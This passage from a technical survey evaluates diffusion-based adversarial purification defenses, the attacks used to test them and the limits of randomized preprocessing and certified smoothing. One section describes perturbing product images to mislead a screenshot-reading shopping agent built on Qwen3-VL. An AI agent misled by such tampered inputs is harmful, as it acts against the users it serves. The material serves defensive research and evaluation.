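Increasing the number of DDPM steps from 10 to 150 had a similar effect, lowering the compression rate from 0.552 to 0.201 and raising fixed-noise accuracy from 0.1% to 35.3%.

The first row of the table is hard to reconcile with the wash-out explanation, because the purifier that never adds the initial noise did best. When the noise is fixed, the noising stage shifts the clean and attacked images by the same amount and reduces the difference between them by only about 5%. Nearly all of the reduction happens during denoising, which moves both images toward more probable ones.

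The denoiser shrinks differences between images more in some directions than in others. For Gaussian data, Yuezhang and Wei show that a step of size h along the score multiplies a difference between two images by 1 − h/σ², where σ² is the variance of the data in the direction of the difference. If h is 0.001, each step leaves 90% of the difference in a direction where natural images hardly vary, with a variance of 0.01, and 20 steps leave 12%. In a direction with a variance of 1, 20 steps leave 98%. The denoiser therefore removes changes that take an image off the manifold of natural images and mostly keeps changes along it.

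The main weakness of the compression rate as a measure of robustness is also that it uses random changes, which lie mostly in the directions that shrink, while an attacker looks for the directions that don't. That may be why two of the three predictions were too high. Liu and colleagues reported 16.80% for a similar DDPM purifier, even further below the predicted 26.0%. On ImageNet, the rate predicts 42.2% for a DDPM purifier, but the fixed-noise BPDA attack had already reduced what seems to be the same purifier to 29.5%. Compression convincingly explains why some robustness survives when the attacker knows the noise, but measuring that robustness still requires an attack.

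### EOT as a transfer attack

Yuezhang and Wei argue that EOT against a diffusion purifier amounts to a transfer attack, computed on one model and tried on another. Each set of random draws turns the purifier into a slightly different model. EOT optimizes the perturbation against the average of these models, but the defense classifies the image with a single new one.

Measurements show that the models differ a great deal. Perturbations computed for two different sets of draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, and the correlation between an EOT perturbation and the one computed for the draws actually used was 0.17. Accuracy was 77.4% when a perturbation computed for one set of draws was tested on another.

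They explain the effect with a simple geometric model. Near a clean image, a perturbation fools the classifier if it goes far enough in one direction, whatever it does in the others. The successful perturbations of a given length form a cap on a sphere, centered on that direction. To test this geometry on the classifier without the purifier, they rotated random perturbations toward the one found by PGD. For most images, accuracy dropped abruptly partway through the rotation, as the model predicts. With the purifier, attacks that were better aligned with the fixed-noise attack left lower accuracy. But every other attack had a similarity to the fixed-noise attack of about 0.2 or less, so the rest of the range is untested.

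EOT is a transfer attack in this sense, but that doesn't mean a stronger attack is available. A fixed-noise perturbation is tailored to one set of draws and works badly on others, where it left accuracy at 77.4%, compared with 59.3% for EOT. An attacker who doesn't know the draws wouldn't benefit from the fixed-noise direction, so EOT's low correlation with it isn't a flaw.

### What DiffBreak's theorem adds

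In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues present a theorem stating that an attack using gradients through the purifier optimizes the whole denoising process, in effect changing the score network's weights so that it produces images the classifier gets wrong. They conclude that such attacks target the score network "rather than the classifier".

The attack doesn't change any weights. The notation in the theorem attaches the input image to the weights as a label, to mark that the network's behavior depends on the image it receives. Without this notation, the proof has three steps:

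1. Write the purified image as a function of the input and of random noise that doesn't depend on the input.
2. Move the gradient inside the average over that noise, which smoothness allows.
3. Estimate the average from N random draws, with an error whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

This is EOT, using the chain rule to compute the gradient for each draw. The theorem proves that averaging full gradients estimates the right quantity, which is a good reason to compute them correctly. It doesn't prove that the attack will succeed or predict how far accuracy will fall. The same argument would hold for any smooth preprocessor, including a blur with random strength.

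The attacker's gradient passes back through the classifier and then the purifier, and the attack can exploit errors in either. A successful attack therefore does not establish that the score network is the weak point. Even with a perfect score network, the classifier would still make mistakes on natural images.

Kassis and colleagues also use the theorem to dispute DiffHammer's claim that a purifier's random draws can pull the attack in conflicting directions. But even the exact gradient of an average can lead to a poor compromise, as in the earlier example where the draws favored either 6 or −6.

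The theorem is based on the sound observation that an attacker can look for inputs on which the score network is inaccurate, but only experiments can show how often such a search succeeds.

### Is unpredictable noise a real defense?

A successful fixed-noise attack shows that some perturbation fools the classifier for a given set of noise draws. It does not show that a single perturbation works on most draws, which a real attacker needs because they must choose the perturbation before the defense draws its noise.

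Suppose a purifier has ten equally likely sets of draws, and each has its own perturbation that fools only that set. A fixed-noise attack would reduce accuracy to 0%. But an attacker who had to guess the draws could not reduce it below 90%, even with perfect gradients and unlimited computation, so this robustness would not depend on hiding the gradient.

In general, for each image,

min over δ of E[ correct(x + δ, ξ) ] ≥ E[ min over δ of correct(x + δ, ξ) ]

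Here δ is a perturbation within the budget, ξ stands for the random draws, and "correct" is 1 if the defense gives the right label and 0 otherwise. The left side is the accuracy when the attacker must choose δ before the draws are made, and the right side is the accuracy when the attacker knows the draws. Fixed-noise accuracy is therefore a lower bound, and the gap above it can be real protection, gradient masking or some of each. Yuezhang and Wei define the whole gap as the part of robustness due to randomness, which is reasonable as a definition but doesn't show that the gap is masking.

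Liu and colleagues argue that at least some of the protection is real. They gave the attacker 128 known sets of random draws and averaged the gradients across them. The resulting perturbation raised the loss only moderately, while one computed for a single known set raised it sharply. They took this as evidence that no single direction works for all draws. However, they computed each perturbation in one step and then scaled it up. Running many steps of PGD against the same 128 sets would be a much better test.

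Results for averaged classifiers are stronger evidence. When Du and colleagues averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications, the random draws hardly affected the result, so the attacker lost little by not knowing them. EOT also targets this averaged classifier directly, which removes most of the mismatch that Yuezhang and Wei describe. DiffPure still kept about 42% accuracy. This may be because, as Liu and colleagues suggest, the loss can rise steeply for any one set of draws and still be smooth on average, since the steep directions differ between sets. They don't think this makes a purifier robust if it classifies each image only once. But even then, an attacker who has to submit the image before the draw can only target the average.

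Diffusion purification may be hiding the gradient if EOT is still a poor attack. Sitawarin and colleagues used less noisy gradients to break random image transformations that had held up well under ordinary EOT, and something similar could happen to diffusion purifiers. But Li and colleagues gained nothing from more samples or more steps, so noisy gradients are probably not the main obstacle at 8/255. Liu and colleagues added a further random correction to DiffPure's denoising, which raised accuracy under attack from 55.96% to 59.77% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%. These changes would be expected whether purification removes perturbations or hides the gradient.

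Some of the gap probably reflects real protection rather than gradient masking, but that protection depends on the attacker having to commit to an image without knowing the noise. An attacker who learns the seed of the random number generator can run the fixed-noise attack. One who can resubmit the same image gets new noise each time, which is why Lucas and colleagues advise against randomness. Kassis and colleagues see more promise in secrecy, and suggest purifiers whose random dynamics attackers can't observe. MagNet relied on similar secrecy, and attackers got around it by training their own copies of the defense.

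## Purifiers redesigned to survive stronger attacks

After attacks with better gradients reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 42% and 48%, defenders began to change the purifier. Some changed how much noise it adds, some trained its denoiser on adversarial examples, and some tried to keep more of the image's content. The most credible new results are between about 48% and 60% for perturbations of size 8/255, still well below those of adversarial training.

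### Changing the amount of noise

Lee and Kim, whose surrogate attack exposed DiffPure's weakness, also proposed a defense that spreads the noise over eight purification runs instead of adding it all at once. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) list the accuracy of this gradual schedule under Lee and Kim's attack as 55.82%, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure. The eight runs take 47 seconds for one ImageNet image on an H100 graphics card, while DiffPure takes four seconds.

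*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* proposes SSNI, which chooses a noise level for each image. An attacked image tends to have a larger score (the direction toward more probable images) than a clean one. SSNI averages the score over several low noise levels, takes its length s, and sets the number of noising steps to

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(s − μ)/τ))

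Here t* is the usual number of steps, μ is the average of s over 5,000 clean images, τ is 20, and b lets the result exceed t*. With t* at 100 and b at 0, an image with an average score length gets 50 steps. An image whose score length is 20 above average gets 73 steps, and one 20 below gets 27.

Adding SSNI to DiffPure raised clean accuracy from 89.7% to 93.3%. Accuracy under attack rose only from 47.98% to 48.63%, about as much as it varied between runs. SSNI therefore helps mostly on clean images, where a lower fixed noise level also improves accuracy.

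*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made the fairer comparison by choosing a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy as SSNI. It tested both on an AI agent that shops on web pages. The agent picked the right product on 75.0% of attacked pages with the fixed level and 56.7% with SSNI. The attack's smooth perturbations had barely raised SSNI's estimate of how much noise to add. These perturbations were up to 64/255, far larger than SSNI was built for, so the result doesn't overturn the CIFAR-10 figures. But it does show that an attacker can weaken SSNI's purification by keeping the score small.

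### NADD and its very noisy start

NADD starts with far more noise than DiffPure and uses the input image to steer the denoising:

1. Add noise with a standard deviation of 16, at least eight times the full range of pixel values.
2. Create a target by adding a short random vector to the input image.
3. At each denoising step, move partly where the denoiser suggests and partly toward the target.
4. When the nominal noise level falls to about 0.585, drop the target and let the denoiser finish alone.

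The update in the third step is

new x = x + (1 − w) · (denoiser's step) + w · (target − x)

where the weight w shrinks as the noise level falls. The random vector's length must lie within a set range, so the target falls in a ring around the input. Nguyen and colleagues intended this to keep the output close enough to preserve the class but too far away to restore the perturbation.

The ring does little to separate the target from the attack. An outer radius of about 0.5 to 0.6 worked well, but changing every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74, so the target is much closer to the attacked image than to the clean one. Keeping the target until the end reduced accuracy under attack to nearly zero.

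Much of NADD's protection must therefore come from the last part of denoising, after it drops the target. By then the noise level is probably no more than 0.585, compared with about 0.33 at the start of DiffPure's denoising, so the effective increase is far smaller than the gap between 0.33 and NADD's initial level of 16. Raising the initial noise, up to 16, still improved accuracy under attack.

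NADD kept 59.52% accuracy with WideResNet-28-10 and 60.01% with WideResNet-70-16 against a PGD attack with 200 steps and 20 EOT samples per step. It needs at most 38 time steps, few enough for the attacker to compute full gradients. But the attacked image enters the purifier both at the start and through the target. GDMP has the same two paths, and attacks on it that missed the second had useless gradients, so NADD's 59.52% is reliable only if the attack followed both.

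NADD's best-known claim is a record 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, measured with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack, almost 12 points higher than under PGD, so the ImageNet figure is probably too high as well. The gain in speed is clearer, since NADD purifies an ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds on an H100.

### Training the purifier on adversarial examples

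DiffPure's denoiser learns to remove random noise and never sees an adversarial perturbation in training. Li and colleagues designed their Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model (ADBM) to remove both. They fine-tune an existing diffusion model with a repeated procedure:

1. Take a training image x₀ and draw a time step and some noise.
2. Denoise the noisy image in one jump, classify the result, and use three steps of PGD to find a perturbation a that makes the classifier wrong.
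3. Train the denoiser to recover x₀ from an image that contains both the noise and part of a.

The image in the third step is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z + rₜ · a

where rₜ is the share of the perturbation that remains at step t. If purification starts at step 100, r is about 0.95 there, 0.26 at step 50 and 0 at the end. This is the "bridge" from the noisy attacked image to the clean one. Li and colleagues chose rₜ so that the purifier can run its usual denoising steps without knowing a.

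Each training step uses the same noise and time step to find the perturbation and to train the denoiser. Redrawing the noise or the time step between the two, or leaving the classifier out of the search for the perturbation, lowered accuracy under attack from 47.7% to about 44%. The classifier never changes, and a purifier trained with one classifier also worked with others.

Against an attack using checkpointed gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples, ADBM kept 47.7% accuracy and DiffPure kept 42.2%. Both used five denoising steps and WideResNet-70-16. ADBM kept 45.7% with a single denoising step, so it provides most of its benefit with a small fraction of the computation DiffPure usually needs.

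Li and colleagues also proved that ADBM would remove a perturbation completely if its training loss reached zero. But the loss can't reach zero in practice, because noise destroys some of the detail the denoiser would need to recover the original image exactly.

Liu and colleagues took a similar approach in Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT). They were concerned that adversarial perturbations don't look like the Gaussian noise a diffusion model is trained on, so they replaced each perturbation's values with random Gaussian ones in the same rank order. If the perturbation is (3, −1, 0.5) and the Gaussian draws are 0.2, −1.4 and 0.9, the result is (0.9, −1.4, 0.2). ADDT mixes the reordered values with ordinary noise and trains the denoiser to remove the mixture.

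ADDT raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76% under 200 PGD steps with 20 EOT samples. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain gains like this, because on a smaller diffusion model, fine-tuning on clean images left accuracy at 47.27%, while ADDT raised it to 51.46%. On ImageNet, however, ADDT raised accuracy only from 35.31% to 35.83%.

Liu and colleagues obtained their highest figure with WideResNet-28-10, 66.41%, using a different diffusion model and a weaker attack, with 20 PGD steps and 10 EOT samples. The stronger attack had lowered the figure for DiffPure with ADDT by more than six points, so it would probably lower this one too.

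### Restoring the relations between patches

A masked autoencoder hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the others, using attention weights to set how much each visible patch contributes. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *AMRM-Pure* that adversarial perturbations disturb these weights. For example, the network normally reconstructed a hole in a roll of tape from a similar hole nearby, but after an attack it also used distant, unrelated patches. The reconstruction error rose along with this disturbance.

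AMRM-Pure therefore looks for a small change to the image that lowers the reconstruction error. It hides some patches, reconstructs them, measures the error, and moves each pixel value a fixed distance in the direction that reduces it:

xₛ = Clip( xₛ₋₁ − λ · sign(∇L_rec(xₛ₋₁)) )

It repeats this step several times, then passes the image to the classifier. In effect, the defender runs PGD to make the image easier to reconstruct. The strongest version uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also works with masked patches, and fine-tunes it with a classification loss. Dou and colleagues reported 62.13% accuracy against a PGD attack with 200 steps, 20 EOT samples and what they call exact gradients.

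This is probably the least reliable of the leading claims. The sign function has a slope of zero everywhere except at zero, so apart from any clipping, the exact derivative of each purification step is the identity. An attack that uses this derivative is the same as BPDA with the identity function, which had badly overstated the robustness of ADP and the long-run energy model. Unless the attack replaced the sign function with something smoother, the exact gradients contained no information about what the purifier does.

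### Comparing the claims

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255. The last column shows either how many purifications the evaluator scored for each image or whose test the evaluation followed.

| Defense | Accuracy | Gradient | PGD steps | EOT samples | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual schedule | 55.82% | Surrogate | 200 | 20 | 1 |
| DiffPure with SSNI | 48.63% | Surrogate | 200 | 20 | Follows Lee and Kim |
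| NADD | 59.52% | Full | 200 | 20 | Follows Lee and Kim |
| ADBM, larger classifier | 47.7% | Checkpointed | 200 | 20 | 1 |
| DiffPure with ADDT | 55.76% | Checkpointed | 200 | 20 | – |
| Newer diffusion model with ADDT | 66.41% | Checkpointed | 20 | 10 | – |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | 62.13% | Exact, through sign steps | 200 | 20 | Follows Li and colleagues |

ADBM and DiffPure with ADDT have the best-supported figures, because they were tested against attacks that combined full gradients with many steps and repeated draws. NADD's figures are comparably well supported if the attacks on it used complete gradients. The results for the gradual schedule and SSNI could be lower against attacks that use full gradients.

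Other groups have tested two of these defenses. SSNI's designers measured 56.05% for the gradual schedule, which confirms the original result, but they used the same kind of surrogate attack, so the test was no harder. Lin and colleagues attacked SSNI, but not on CIFAR-10. The remaining figures in the table come from attacks run by each defense's own designers. AMRM-Pure's comparison lists ADBM at 47.70% and ADDT at 55.76%, but these match the published results and appear to be copied from them.

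Other redesigned purifiers have done poorly when outside researchers attacked them. Li and colleagues measured 13.28% accuracy under attack for ScoreOpt. They measured 43.75% for a version of DiffPure with added Langevin steps, which is within the margin of error of DiffPure's 42.2%.

Adversarial training remains far ahead of purification at this budget. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey, at 75.28%, is about 15 points above NADD and 20 above DiffPure with ADDT. An adversarially trained network also classifies an image in a single pass, while a purifier must run a diffusion model first. AMRM-Pure's strongest version took 29.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 32, compared with 12.4 seconds for DiffPure on the same graphics card.

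Purifiers do better when the attack differs from the one used in training. Li and colleagues compared ADBM with a 2023 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

| Attack | Adversarial training | ADBM |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 70.72% | 47.7% |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 28.98% | 63.3% |
| ℓ1, 12 | 8.48% | 49.6% |

ADBM was also trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, so the comparison is reasonably fair. A network trained against all three kinds of attack would be a stronger baseline.

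### Screenshots read by web agents

AI agents that shop or browse often work from screenshots, and anyone who supplies an image for a web page can tamper with that image. Lin and colleagues tested an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. Each test page named a product and showed five product cards, and the attacker altered the photo on one card that showed a different product by up to 64/255. The changes were visible, but people could still recognize the products.

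The main purifier was Divide-and-Conquer, which adds more noise in the areas the model attends to. Its standard code shrinks every image to 256 by 256 pixels, which lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 percentage points on questions about text in photographs. Cutting each image into overlapping tiles at its original resolution and voting over 20 purifications reduced the loss to 4.0 points.

The table shows how often the agent chose correctly on 60 shopping pages, first when the attacker didn't know about the defense and then when the attack targeted it.

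| Defense | Loss of clean accuracy | Attacker unaware | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Fixed noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Removing Divide-and-Conquer's attention mask made no clear difference, so most of the benefit came from the overall noise level.

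The adaptive attack used checkpointing to compute exact gradients through every tile and denoising step. It ran for 60 steps, with two noise draws per step. To check whether that was enough, Lin and colleagues extended the attack to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 pages. Accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95% to 80%, so the original attack had not reached full strength. Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. Using eight noise draws instead of two made almost no difference.

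Lin and colleagues also checked for gradient masking by varying the perturbation budget on ten pages. With Divide-and-Conquer, accuracy was 70% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The small rise means little with so few pages, and the later drop shows that the gradients were useful to the attack. But 30% is high for changes of up to half the pixel range, and the researchers describe their adaptive results as upper bounds.

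### Audio deepfakes

An audio deepfake detector relies on faint traces that speech synthesis leaves in a recording. An attacker can hide these traces with a small perturbation, but heavy purification can also erase them. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) therefore purify strongly only when a recording looks suspicious.

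The system converts the sound to a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and purifies it lightly with an image diffusion model. It then checks how far the detector's "genuine" score has fallen. If the drop is unusually large compared with those for unattacked recordings, the system purifies the original recording again with much more noise. Otherwise it gives the detector the original recording unchanged.

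Kayhan and Yan measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. They added the rates with and without an attack, so lower totals are better. Against attackers who didn't know about the defense, the total for the AASIST detector was 53.78% with no defense, 12.56% with uniform diffusion purification and 5.61% with the new system.

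The adaptive test was much weaker than the one for web agents. It used BPDA with the identity function, 20 PGD steps and eight EOT samples on 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings. Even so, the new system's total for AASIST was 25.00%, worse than the 20.00% from rounding the audio values. On a second detector, RawGAT-ST, the new system did best, with 14.17% against 15.83% for the best simple filter.

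The check for suspicious recordings works much like feature squeezing and probably shares its weakness. A recording that the detector still classifies as genuine after the light purification would avoid the strong purification, and BPDA with the identity function is a poor way to search for such recordings.

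## What a preprocessing step can and cannot guarantee

Attackers have defeated nearly every preprocessor that outside researchers have tested thoroughly, and several arguments suggest that this will continue. A filter has to preserve the features that decide the class, and an attacker can change those. A random filter may stop helping once the classifier learns to ignore it. An attacker who can keep resubmitting an image may eventually succeed by chance. These arguments explain many of the failures, but none proves that preprocessing can't work. One method, randomized smoothing, has been proven to work, although the proof covers only small changes.

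### A filter has to preserve what the classifier needs

A preprocessor g is useful only if the classifier f can still tell cats from dogs afterward. Suppose f(g(x)) correctly labels one photograph of a cat and one of a dog. If an attacker gradually blends the first into the second, the label has to change at some point. Any useful preprocessor therefore leaves the defended classifier with a decision boundary.

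A defended classifier still has a decision boundary, but that boundary may be far from the original image. If the label changes only when the picture looks half cat and half dog, the attacker needs a change that anyone would notice, and the defense has worked. For simple images, a minimum distance can be proved, as Chen and colleagues did for MNIST digits after rounding them to two shades.

An impossibility theorem would have to show that every preprocessor g leaves the decision boundary close to many images. This can be true only if robust classification is itself impossible, because a preprocessor could contain a robust classifier. It could classify an image as a cat, for example, and output a stock photograph of a cat. The system would be as robust as the classifier inside g. Nobody would build such a system, but it suggests that cleaning an image against an informed attacker may be no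 easier than classifying it robustly.

A preprocessor can also add weaknesses. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) put APE-GAN and two other denoising networks in front of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked both parts together. The denoisers could make the classifiers significantly less robust than they were alone. In one test, denoising amplified the perturbation, raising the average ℓ1 distance between the attacked images and the originals from 7.51 to 18.68.

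The denoisers had been trained only on adversarial examples for the classifier alone. Retraining them on examples computed against the full system recovered part of the lost robustness. Zhou and colleagues then added a penalty for changes that an attack causes in the classifier's internal features, which helped further. This amounts to adversarial training of the preprocessor g instead of the classifier f, so the owner no longer avoids the extra computation that adversarial training requires.

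### When the classifier gets used to the randomness

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue more specifically against random filters. They call a classifier invariant to a random filter if it gives the same label with and without the filter. A classifier that isn't invariant makes mistakes on clean images, so owners usually retrain it on filtered ones. But if the classifier becomes invariant on every possible input, including attacked images, the filter no longer changes any label and so provides no protection.

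They proved a version of this for a very simple problem. Each input is a single number x, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The best classifier uses the sign of x, and the attacker can move x by up to 1.

The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 to each input. This shifts the inputs upward, so the owner moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1. The owner then takes a majority vote over many random draws, which averages out the noise and restores the original classifier.

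Gao and colleagues measured robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. The table also includes a measure derived from their formulas, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right both with and without the attack.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive | All inputs right with and without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
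| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, original boundary | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, adjusted boundary | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

By the theorem, invariance strictly increases and robustness strictly decreases as the boundary moves toward 1 and the owner then adds voting. By the paper's measure, the noise first raises robustness from 59.4% to 70.4%, but the owner then loses that entire gain in recovering clean accuracy.

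The last column strengthens the case against the noise. Adding noise never increases the number of protected inputs and only lowers clean accuracy, which leaves the attacker fewer correct predictions to change. Gao and colleagues similarly concluded that the apparent robustness comes from errors the defense introduces.

The theorem leaves out two things that matter for images. When the input is a single number, the attacker knows which way to push regardless of the noise. With an image, the best direction can change from one random draw to the next, and diffusion purifiers seem to get some protection from this. The theorem also treats invariance as a property of all inputs together, but a good purifier would leave the label unchanged on clean images and change it back on attacked ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and recommend that future defenses aim for it.

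### Random defenses against ordinary PGD

Gao and colleagues also tested whether attackers had needed expectation over transformation (EOT) to break earlier random defenses. They reran five published attacks with one random draw per step instead of many. All five original attacks had succeeded every time.

| Defense | Gradients per image with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
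| Random cropping | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation function | 100,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detector that adds noise | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Ordinary attacks work here because each step uses a new random draw, so many small steps average over the randomness. However, only the first two defenses are random filters placed in front of a classifier. According to the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, the discontinuous activation isn't random, and the study included it because the earlier attack had relied heavily on averaging. In a further test that supports the claim, 50 ordinary PGD steps fooled the classifier on every image despite random rotations of up to 90 degrees.

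Averaging gradients over several random draws did help the attacker when the defense was more random. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on ImageNet, an attack that took 1,000 steps with one draw per step produced the attacker's chosen label on 34.8% of images. An attack that took 100 steps with ten draws per step used the same number of gradients and succeeded on 40.3%.

### What retraining does to real classifiers

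To test the trade-off on real networks, Gao and colleagues attacked classifiers before and after retraining them on the defense's output. With up to six BaRT transformations on Imagenette, retraining raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. They also tested a defense that adds Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on 500 noisy copies. The attacker tried to make the classifier label every image a truck, using perturbations of at most 8/255.

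| Noise (σ) | Clean accuracy before retraining | Attack success before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 52.1% | 83.6% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 1.1% | 77.9% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 0.0% | 71.1% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 12.3% |

The attack became more successful after retraining, as the theory predicts. But the robustness before retraining was worthless, because the classifiers had only 10% to 15% accuracy on ten classes, which is barely better than guessing. The retrained classifiers also retained some robustness, and the attack succeeded less often against those that handled more noise.

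In the one-number problem, the best classifier is the same with or without the noise, so voting just reproduces the original classifier. A real network that trains on noisy images can learn different features and become more robust than the original. These figures probably overstate its robustness, however, because forcing one particular wrong label is harder than forcing any wrong label.

Gao and colleagues also applied their argument to DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it. They reasoned that a perfect denoiser would restore full invariance and leave no extra robustness. They could not test this because attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware. They warned that DiffPure's original evaluation had used too few attack steps and random draws. Later attacks confirmed this, but DiffPure still kept some robustness, so their argument explains only part of the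 result.

The same group's blog post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, says that random preprocessing makes attacks harder for someone who can't see the defense and can make only a few queries. It reports no evidence that random preprocessing works against a white-box attacker, with randomized smoothing as the only exception.

### An attacker who keeps trying

An attacker who can resubmit an image to a randomized defense needs the classifier to make only one mistake, which is the assumption behind worst-of-N scoring. Lucas and colleagues call this the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. The attacker needs only the returned label, not gradients or any knowledge of the model.

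Running a defense on a fixed random seed removes this weakness, because resubmitting an image then gives the same result. Lucas and colleagues found that fresh noise did worse than a fixed seed even in randomized smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, grouped the results into votes of different sizes, and saw the difference at every size they tried, including the usual 100 copies.

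Voting over more noisy copies of an image can make mistakes so rare that retrying is hopeless for most images. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of the noisy copies, a vote of 100 goes wrong less than once in 10²² attempts. If it is wrong on 45% of them, and always gives the same wrong label, the vote goes wrong about 13% of the time. Retrying therefore helps mainly on images where the vote is already close. It also doesn't help against filters without randomness, which return the same output each time. Lucas and colleagues found that smoothing withstood PGD about equally well with a fixed seed as with a random one, but a diffusion purifier loses much of its robustness if an attacker learns the seed.

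### Noise, denoise and vote

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one whose answer provably stays the same within some distance of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact distance for Gaussian noise. With a denoiser added, the procedure has four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
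2. Remove the noise with a denoiser.
3. Classify the result.
4. Repeat with fresh noise many times and return the most common label.

This is close to running DiffPure many times and taking a vote. The difference is that the votes also provide a guarantee. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

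R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. A Gaussian variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. In practice, evaluators assume the worst case, in which all the other votes go to the runner-up. The formula then becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16.

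The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the attacker's perturbation shifts the whole cloud without changing its shape. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. If 99% of the cloud is on the correct side, this boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the center, a distance of 1.16. A perturbation of length 0.5 moves the center one standard deviation closer to the boundary, and at least 90.8% of the copies still get the right label. The vote can't fall to 50% unless the shift is at least 1.16.

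The proof uses no information about the classifier or denoiser except how often each label comes up. The guarantee therefore holds however good the attacker's gradients are and whether or not the denoiser hides them. It holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system except the noise it will draw. Guaranteeing a larger radius would require more information about the classifier.

### How many samples a certificate needs

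Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so evaluators estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is below 50%, the procedure abstains.

With σ = 0.5, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 certify a radius of about 1.15, almost the ideal 1.16. But 99 votes out of 100 certify only about 0.67, because such a small sample could easily have come from a much less reliable classifier. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 can't certify more than about 3.8σ.

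Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using classifiers that needed no denoiser. Returning a label without a certificate is much faster, and took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies. However, within the certified radius, an attacker can still bring the vote close to a tie, so that the system often abstains, even though the attacker can't change which label is really the most common.

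The certificate also guarantees only that the predicted label doesn't change, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if its predicted label is correct and its certified radius is at least the stated perturbation size.

### Removing the defender's noise instead of the attacker's

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which makes p_A small. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead put a denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier. On ImageNet, this raised a ResNet-50's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. The accuracy was 31% when they had no access to the classifier's weights and trained the denoiser using other networks as stand-ins. They also certified four commercial image-recognition services this way, including Google's and Microsoft's.

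Salman and colleagues' denoiser has an easier task than the purifiers described earlier. It only has to remove Gaussian noise, which the defender adds and can therefore train on, rather than the attacker's perturbation, which could take almost any form. The team found that the best denoisers learned to preserve the classifier's label as well as the pixels.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. They find the diffusion step whose noise matches σ, which is where

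(1 − ᾱₜ) / ᾱₜ = σ²

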